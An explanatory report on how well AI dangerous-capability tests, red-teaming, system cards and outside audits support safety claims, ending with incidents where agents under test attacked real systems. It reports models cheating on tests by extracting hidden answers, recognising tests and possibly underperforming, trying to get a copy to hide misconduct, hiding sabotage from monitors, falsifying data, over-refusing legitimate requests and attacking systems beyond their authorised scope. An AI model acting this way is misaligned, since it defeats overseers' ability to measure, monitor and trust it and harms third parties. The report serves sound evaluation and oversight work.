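The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any test. In all three cases the developer could truthfully report that its model did not reach the threshold. With the best test, that result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 30 per cent to 4, while with the worst it hardly changes the chance. A test that caught only 5 per cent of dangerous models would flag them as often as harmless ones, so the chance would stay at 30 per cent however carefully the developer ran it.

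A board that wanted the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing to be below 1 per cent would need a test that catches about 98 per cent of dangerous models. Several weaker tests can help, but only if they miss dangerous models for different reasons. Two tests that each catch 60 per cent, and miss independently, bring the chance down to about 7 per cent. If both miss the same models, for instance because the testers used the same poor prompts, the chance stays at around 15 per cent.

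The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. A developer that begins at 5 per cent and uses the worst test in the table ends at about 4 per cent, so it had nearly all of its confidence before it tested anything. A developer that begins at 30 per cent and uses the best test also ends at about 4 per cent.

### Tests that could not have found the problem

Safety researchers who study older industries call a safety activity probatively blind when it gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems" (Rae and Alexander, 2017, *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*). The term applies to a particular use of a method, so even a good method can be probatively blind when someone applies it badly.

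The batteries of the Boeing 787 are an example. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, CT-scanned every battery for stray particles and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them in flight, American investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either defect. They found many such defects when they took batteries apart. The aircraft's safety assessment had estimated that a battery cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight-hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight-hours.

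Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA mistook a lack of evidence of a problem for evidence that there was no problem. Insulating foam had repeatedly broken off the shuttle's fuel tank. A report for a flight shortly before the accident gave a 99 per cent probability that no foam would come off one area of the tank. The report left out several known losses and counted the foam as having stayed in place on flights where nobody had recorded its condition. Investigators later estimated the chance of foam coming off that area at 10 per cent.

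Rae and Alexander picked four disasters and worked backwards from the official reports, so their cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how often. They offer only tentative hypotheses about its causes and warn that people usually recognise it only in hindsight. A reviewer can still use the cases to question a developer before anything goes wrong.

- Has this test ever caught a model that you knew had the ability? GS Yuasa could have scanned a battery with a known defect and seen at once that the scanner missed it.
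- What result would have made you say that the model had reached the threshold, and did you write it down before the test?
- How often did you repeat the test or change its conditions, and which results did you set aside? On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested a cement seal three times and got a bad result each time. They put it down to a "bladder effect" nobody had heard of, switched to a different pipe, and accepted that result. The rig blew out the same day, and 11 people died.
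- Do you check reassuring results as hard as alarming ones? During Columbia's last flight a computer model predicted dangerous damage, and the engineers discounted it because they thought the model was too conservative.
- Which doubts did the testers have, and did the board hear them? Columbia's engineers were unsure of their analysis, but by the time it reached the mission's managers most of the uncertainty had gone.
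- What would you have done if the test had gone badly a week before launch?
- When did a test last change a decision?

The last question follows Rae and Alexander's suggestion for studying organisations that have not had an accident. A company whose tests have never led to a delayed release or an added safeguard may have had safe models, or it may be testing for show. Its answers to the other questions should help distinguish the two.

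### Why tests miss abilities

Weak elicitation is the most obvious reason an evaluation can underestimate a model. If testers use worse prompts or tools than a determined attacker would, the results reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's capability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models in this way and publish too little for outsiders to work out by how much. The lack of disclosure matters more to a reviewer, because a developer can fix it by publishing what it tried.

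A saturated test can no longer show that a new model is more dangerous than the last, because both score near the top. Near-perfect scores also cannot support a claim that the ability is absent. The developer then has to use harder tests or rely on argument, as OpenAI did with o3.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may also recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could also underperform on purpose, either because a person told it to or of its own accord. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but concedes that its ways of measuring recognition are imperfect. Recognition is a particular problem for the arithmetic above because it can affect every test at once, in which case ten clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

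On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety evaluations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its central admission that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with details as minor as the order of the answer options or whether a question is multiple-choice. Anthropic also criticizes tests that consist of a single prompt, because people often extract harmful information step by step, and a model that responds appropriately to the first message may no longer do so by the fifth. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's remedy, in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

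Anthropic is also wary of using AI models to grade the answers. Such a grader may pass a response that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. It may also give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers from models made by the same company as the grader. Anthropic wants developers to check these graders against human experts and to report the statistical uncertainty of their results.

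Much of the paper is about how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses, and some of the faults it lists have the opposite effect in a test of ability. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may recognise them and score too well. This makes the model look safer than it is on a test of refusals, but more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skill. A reviewer who learns that a test was contaminated therefore needs to know what a high score means on that test before deciding which way to adjust the result.

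Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published weeks after the company's first framework, already warned that many test suites were limited indicators of what models can do and how safe they are. Anthropic had tied its safeguards to test results while saying publicly that such results were often poor evidence. That is defensible if the framework accounts for bad tests.

### Three readings of one model

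METR (2026) faced several of these problems at once when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to check its work.

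The result depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring attempts that use shortcuts has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and regards anything beyond 270 hours as far outside the range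 its tasks can measure.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is reasonable, and METR was open about it. However, the trend is weakest as evidence about a model that departs from it, which is the one case a threshold is meant to catch. Finding that the model was below "Critical" also does not show whether it had reached "High".

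OpenAI had shared incidents from its internal use of the model with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. The incidents were a check on OpenAI's ability to detect problems, as a battery with a known defect would have been at GS Yuasa. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that nobody could tell which from ordinary tests before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

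### When scores overstate the danger

Test scores can also alarm people without good reason. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biology. If that skill carried over to the laboratory, beginners should do much better there with a chatbot than with a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

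Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial did find hints of a benefit. In the group with AI models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to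 2.62.

A trial, like a capability evaluation, can fail to detect something real. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who initially thought a doubling as likely as no effect should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40 after the non-significant result, assuming the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate. For a tripling, the same calculation gives about 22 per cent.

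Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and users are getting better at working with them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which would be a further obstacle for a real attacker. The trial is therefore good evidence that a high score on a written test does not translate directly into practical help. It is weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave no help, and it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

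### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises developers for writing their frameworks as if test results were never wrong. The paper, which reviews five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though the views are the writers' own. It argues that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later get more out of the model, but that developers treat the result as an upper bound. To illustrate the problem, it adds qualifiers to the companies' sentences, such as inserting "we assess to" before "pose risks of severe harm" in Google DeepMind's description of models.

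Collman and colleagues' best point is that OpenAI's first framework made it easier to correct false alarms than missed dangers. OpenAI could investigate further and overrule a test result that suggested a model was dangerous, but it had no means of finding out if a test had wrongly cleared a model. Corrections would therefore mostly favour release. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish the figures needed for the arithmetic above: how likely their tests are to miss a dangerous ability, how likely the tests are to raise a false alarm, and what balance between the two the developers accept.

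The claim that a score is a lower bound on a model's ability holds when the model solves a task honestly and might do better with more help, but not when it has cheated or seen the questions before. The laboratory trial also suggests that a score can greatly overstate how much help a beginner gets in practice. The missing figures are hard to produce, too. A developer can estimate how often a test catches an ability by trying it on models known to have that ability, but there may be no such model when the ability is new. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess is better than nothing, as long as the developer labels it as one. They also believe that an honest estimate of total risk would show that development should stop, but their point about false negatives doesn't depend on that belief.

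*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) raises similar concerns. It treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic infers it from test scores and sorts models into safety levels. One can then ask whether the levels track the real risk (validity) and whether different assessors would put the same model at the same level (reliability).

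On validity, Kasirzadeh points out that Anthropic's policy calls for assessing one model at a time, although an attacker could combine several models that each pass. The policy also counts only harm that a model causes directly, which leaves out longer chains of events such as an arms race. It defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage but doesn't justify these figures, so a company could argue for higher ones to avoid stricter rules. The highest safety levels had not yet been defined, and she feared this would suggest that safeguards could always keep up with capabilities. She also doubts that red-teaming can cover everything an attacker might try.

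The last problem she raises is that nobody is held responsible for a false negative. She suggests linking a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models. This would give the developer a reason to look for its own mistakes, but only if somebody else could find them. For instance, a regulator could arrange for released models to be retested a year later with better methods, and compare the results with what the developer first reported.

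### Safety margins and "cannot rule out"

Defenders of the frameworks reasonably reply that a developer does not need a perfect test if it acts before the test gives a clear answer. It can set its threshold for action well below the dangerous level, or apply stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule the ability out. Kasirzadeh herself asks for a larger margin of this kind.

A "cannot rule out" rule gives a developer a reason to use better tests. Suppose a company must add safeguards unless the chance of a dangerous ability is below 5 per cent. A clean result on the best of the three tests in the earlier table lowers the chance to 4 per cent, so the company may release the model without the added safeguards. A clean result on either of the other tests doesn't lower it enough. A poor test therefore costs the company money under this rule, whereas it would benefit a company that had to act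 only once danger was shown. The company still has a reason to exaggerate how good its test is, so an outsider should check the claim.

The rule produces more false alarms, but they can be worth it. If the safeguards work, a 15 per cent chance of danger justifies them whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about seven times their cost. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* applies similar reasoning to a real case. It finds no strong evidence in existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because the tests may miss important physical obstacles. Yet it considers Anthropic largely justified in activating its third level of safeguards as a precaution, because the tests make the danger plausible. The laboratory trial does not refute that decision, since it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

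Developers do use such rules. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 included "early warning evaluations", with an alert level meant to flag when a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's framework of March 2025 required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The charge that frameworks ignore uncertainty is therefore too sweeping, even for the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed.

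But a margin protects against only some errors. Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous at 70 per cent on some test, and sets its alarm threshold at 50. If poor prompts lower the score by ten points, a model that should score 70 scores 60 and still triggers the alarm. If the model recognises the test and deliberately scores 20, it doesn't trigger the alarm, and even a threshold of 30 would miss it. The developer needs other evidence against that kind of error, such as results from running the test on a model it knows to be capable.

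A company can also avoid the problem by applying the safeguards to every model, whatever the tests show. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the version that took effect in February 2026, the blogger Zvi expects Anthropic to keep applying its third level of safeguards to all its models. A false negative would then remove no protection at that level. For higher levels, Zvi describes a policy that relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", which Anthropic sets out in risk reports every three to six months. No fixed rule requires that argument to allow for abilities the tests missed, so each report may or may not do so.

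The most drastic response to uncertainty is to stop. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, a finding of "we cannot rule it out" may still lead Anthropic to add a filter, but no longer obliges it to stop. A regulator who finds those words in a company's report should check what the company's framework requires it to do next.

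## Judging red-teaming, outside assessments and what is published about them

Red-teaming is the search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail, whereas capability evaluations measure what the model can do. A developer may use its own staff for red-teaming or bring in outsiders. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, which describes a new model's tests and safeguards and is all that most people outside the company see.

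### Two meanings of red-teaming

Red-teaming began in military war games, and computer security specialists later adopted it. In a typical security exercise, a bank hires a team to break into its network and warns only a few managers. The bank learns whether its staff notice the intrusion, how long they take to notice it, and whether they can stop it.

In AI, red-teamers mostly try to make a model produce something it should refuse, and the result is a collection of bad outputs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises this focus on model flaws as too narrow, and calls red-teaming a small part of the tools that AI safety and security need. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. As with the engineering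 terms that Khlaaf and Myers West complain about, an official who knows the older meaning from those fields may assume the developer has done more than it has.

A bank that catches its red team within an hour has evidence that it can catch a similar intruder, though perhaps not a more patient one. When a developer's red team extracts dangerous instructions from a model, the developer learns that the model can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use, whether staff would notice, or whether anyone could use the output to do harm.

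Some AI red-teaming is closer to the older kind. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as imitating real attacks on whole systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable public model, describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a replica of the company's internal services and hide the sabotage from monitoring software. A monitor built for the test, with access to everything Astra did, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system pages the security team only for sufficiently serious alerts, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering a page. OpenAI does not report whether the security team would have stopped the sabotage in time, which is what a bank would most want to know.

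### What 300 clean attempts are worth

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all 300 would fail would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely. The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. When a large number of attempts all fail, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

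At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The team would need about three million attempts without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that there would be no more than one failure a day. These figures assume that every use is an attack. Most uses are harmless, so the team also needs to estimate how many people will try the attacks it tested.

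Even the 1 per cent limit is optimistic against determined attackers. It holds only if real attacks resemble the team's attempts, but attackers drop what fails, build on what nearly works, and share what succeeds. Even an attacker who learned nothing, with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, would have a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

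OpenAI's results show how much a failure rate depends on the attacker. The company used AI models to write prompts that would break its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 5.8 per cent of the prompts on high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low, because the attackers aimed the prompts at them. By the same reasoning, Astra's score doesn't show how it would do against prompts aimed at Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which suggests that the improvement is general. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust to its answers. The tests left out the filters that OpenAI adds in production, so the full product should be harder to break.

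Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, ran 1,810 attacks against Astra with its safeguards on. The attacks used text from untrusted sources to try to make the model act against its user. Astra resisted them much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would still succeed in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for Sol.

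### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed published research and recent cases of red-teaming in the AI industry. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They criticized vague public claims about red-teaming but allowed that companies might use it effectively in private. They also drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises.

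The criticism still fits a company that says only that it has red-teamed its model, but it fits OpenAI's work on Astra less well. One part of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip just to run the model under attack. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. They found new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and OpenAI took measures against them.

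In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests. Red-teaming that finds such weaknesses is useful if the developer then repairs them, but it doesn't support a claim that the model is secure. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

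### What a system card leaves open

Outsiders have to judge red-teaming and external assessments from what the developer publishes. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have adopted system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. OpenAI's card for Astra is long and detailed, but it leaves important questions about the outside testing unanswered. The testers included four private red-teaming firms and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

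| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four firms looked for jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's policies and leave the model capable of the task | The firms' names and how many attempts they made |
| Time allowed | Apollo had three days | How long the four firms and AISI had |
| Access | The firms could see which layer of safeguards had blocked them; Apollo could read Astra's reasoning | What the firms asked for and did not get |
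| Failures found | None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | How many lesser jailbreaks they found |
| Fixes retested | Known jailbreaks had not become materially more effective; OpenAI acted on the new ones | How well the new fixes held up |
| Decisions changed | An internal report on safeguards informed the decision to release | Whether any outside finding changed a decision |

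OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that gave access to forbidden content and left the model's abilities sufficiently intact, so the entry on failures does not show that the firms found none. Those criteria are a sensible way to rank jailbreaks by severity, but readers also need to know how many fell short, because an attacker may be able to improve one of them.

According to the card, Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm false data would do, which puts its failure rate with those prompts below about 0.015 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But in 41 per cent of samples at one setting, and 51 per cent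 at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and more runs would not solve this problem. Apollo's view also partly reflects how little time it had.

On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, after slightly changing some of its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5 per cent of runs on the version of the test in the main card, but in 7.3 per cent on the new version. OpenAI retested Astra too, so readers can compare models within the appendix, but not between the appendix and the main card. For details of the new models' safeguards, OpenAI refers readers to the separate GPT-5.6 card. It warns that some of Luna's good scores against jailbreaks may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

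### What the AI Security Institute added

AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its task. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra attacked outside suppliers of open-source software in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

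OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. In one, the company planted an unauthorised shortcut in very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI writes in the card's opening summary that Astra is stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Yet AISI reports that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Both results can be correct, because a model may avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. A company that plans to give Astra internet access would learn more from AISI's test than from OpenAI's summary.

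AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task. AISI is running further experiments on this.

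The timing limited how useful the test was to the public. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, the date on the card. The card includes AISI's counts, and its change log does not list them as a later addition, so OpenAI apparently knew about the problem and disclosed it on the day of release. AISI published its own account 25 days later, on 28 September. It compared Astra with previous OpenAI models, which the card's description of AISI's test does not do, though AISI may have made the comparison only after the card came out.

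The outside test revealed a kind of failure that OpenAI's shortcut test had missed, but the card doesn't link this finding to any change in the release. OpenAI did start monitoring customers' use of Astra for signs of unauthorised action, but it attributes this to its experience using the model internally. A regulator could find out whether AISI's result affected the release by asking when OpenAI received it, who discussed it, and what they decided.

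### Selective publication and necessary secrecy

A company can mislead readers by publishing only some of its results, even if they are all true. Suppose a safeguard fails in 2 per cent of attempts, and ten outside teams each make 50 attempts. Each team has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing, so about four of them will probably report a clean result. If the company publishes only those four, readers see 200 attempts without a failure and calculate that the failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. The full record would show about ten failures in 500 attempts, or 2 per cent.

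Readers can check for omissions when assessors publish their own accounts. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. For a set of shorter challenges, OpenAI gives only Astra's average success rates, which were 100, 100 and 52 per cent in three categories. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94, 85 and 51 per cent. Omitting those scores makes Astra's gain in dangerous ability look larger than it was, which hardly makes the model look safer. OpenAI's card also leaves out Irregular's overall judgement that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although it lists some of the severe flaws the model found.

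Other omissions protect the public. During testing, Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI is withholding the products' names because some users' systems may still be unpatched. Publishing a working jailbreak or a detailed scenario for a biological attack would also help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies have to keep many such details confidential. It proposes that assessors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

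Confidentiality does not explain most of the gaps in the table above. OpenAI could state how long the four firms worked, how many lesser jailbreaks they found, and how many of these still worked on the day of release, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

When developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. A company that chooses its assessor can look for a lenient one, and an assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its findings. Even an honest assessor can miss problems if its access is limited. If the developer can also block publication, the public may see only the favourable reports.

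OpenAI says its longstanding relationships with the four private firms are an advantage because the testers learn its policies and improve their attacks from one launch to the next. That is plausible, but a firm that has worked on several launches also has more to lose by displeasing OpenAI. The card doesn't say how OpenAI pays these firms or whether they may publish their findings.

AISI is a government body and doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on them for access, since it describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company that disliked a report could offer less time or access for the next model. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, and it published AISI's unwelcome findings in its own card. But AISI says that it had too little time for a deep analysis of how well humans can monitor Astra, and that it could not complete the tests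 in which Astra acts on its own.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor, and new ways of paying auditors to make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors should be able to define their own tests and criteria, and companies should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies.

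### Levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. As the level rises, they depend less on the company's word and examine more of the company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

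Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at level 4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

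On this scale, none of the outside tests of Astra is likely to rank above level 1. Apollo spent three days on one model, and the four firms looked for one kind of failure. A level describes how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. A level 2 audit could find good evidence that a company is careless. A company that advertises its level without the auditor's conclusions would therefore invite false assurance.

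Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A buyer who relies on tests from before 3 September should ask whether they covered always-on agents.

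The proposal comes partly from people who would benefit from it. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, which already assess models for developers, and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes auditing. They recommend that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, which would increase demand for audits. Their stake in auditing is a reason to have someone else judge whether the audits work, though it doesn't undermine the argument for independent checks. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for funding to study the quality of auditors. A company can also decline an audit unless a law requires one.

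### One-off reports and continuing schemes

A red team works for days or weeks, while users keep finding problems for as long as a model is available. Suppose a flaw appears in one use in 100,000. A team that makes 300 attempts has a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing it. A million uses a day would produce about ten cases a day, and a reporting scheme could collect reports of them if users recognised the problem and knew where to report it. Criminals will not report the flaws they exploit, so developers still need red teams to look for them.

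Software security has an established practice for such reports, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and the maker repairs it before the details become public. OpenAI and Irregular are following this practice for the flaws that Astra found in other companies' software. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far it could be adapted to the safeguards of AI models. One difficulty is that a blocked jailbreak may work again after small changes, whereas a software flaw often has a definite repair.

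People who report flaws also need protection. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly attempt certain kinds of attack, and an honest researcher can look like an attacker. The company acknowledges that this approach is imprecise and may flag legitimate defensive work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors for good-faith research that follows established practice.

Red-teaming before launch could displace this slower work because it gives a company something to publish on launch day, when customers and journalists are paying attention. OpenAI says it does both. The firms it hires submit their attacks so that weaknesses can be fixed quickly, and a response team handles those that people discover after release. But the card doesn't report how many outside reports OpenAI received or how long the repairs took, so a reader cannot tell how active the response team is. An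 auditor who suspects displacement should ask for those two figures over several years, along with the staff and money that went to each kind of work. If repairs slowed as spending on launch reports grew, while the number of outside reports stayed about the same, the auditor would have reason to suspect that launch work was displacing repairs.

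## Controlling the risks of the tests themselves

Evaluations and red-teaming can themselves cause harm. Testers often assess how much a model could help an attacker by switching off its safeguards and telling it to break into something. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that models under test had attacked real people or organisations.

Older industries treat a dangerous test as a hazard in its own right. Before it starts, engineers analyse what could go wrong, set limits on the conditions, and decide who will monitor them and who can stop the test. For example, if American nuclear operators plan a test that their safety analysis does not describe, they must assess whether it needs the regulator's permission.

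The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 happened during a safety test. Operators wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The plant's managers saw this as a test of electrical equipment and did not have the reactor's designers review it. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts, but the operators ran the test at about 200, where the reactor was unstable, and with some of its protections disabled. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. An international review in 1992 put much of the blame on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise the power as they entered the core. Some of the designers already knew about that flaw, so their review might have prevented the test from going ahead as it did.

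### Tests that reached real systems

The tests of 2026 used agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The fullest accounts come from the testers: a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Measure hacking ability in exercises with a hidden piece of data to find | Compare a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models |
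| Safeguards off | Filters against hacking; the instructions and monitoring used in products were also absent | Filters and monitoring against misuse; the models kept their safety training | The developers' filters against hacking |
| Internet access | Blocked, or so OpenAI intended | Left on by mistake | Left on by choice |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, and customers of two other services | Three organisations | Maintainers of open-source software and other people; AISI found no resulting harm |
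| How it came to light | Hugging Face noticed first; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July | A review of 141,006 past runs, begun on 23 July | A security alert on 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July, ten days after agents began to compromise Hugging Face's live systems | 30 July, about three months after the earliest incidents | 4 August, ten days after the first unsanctioned action |

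OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's own findings, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

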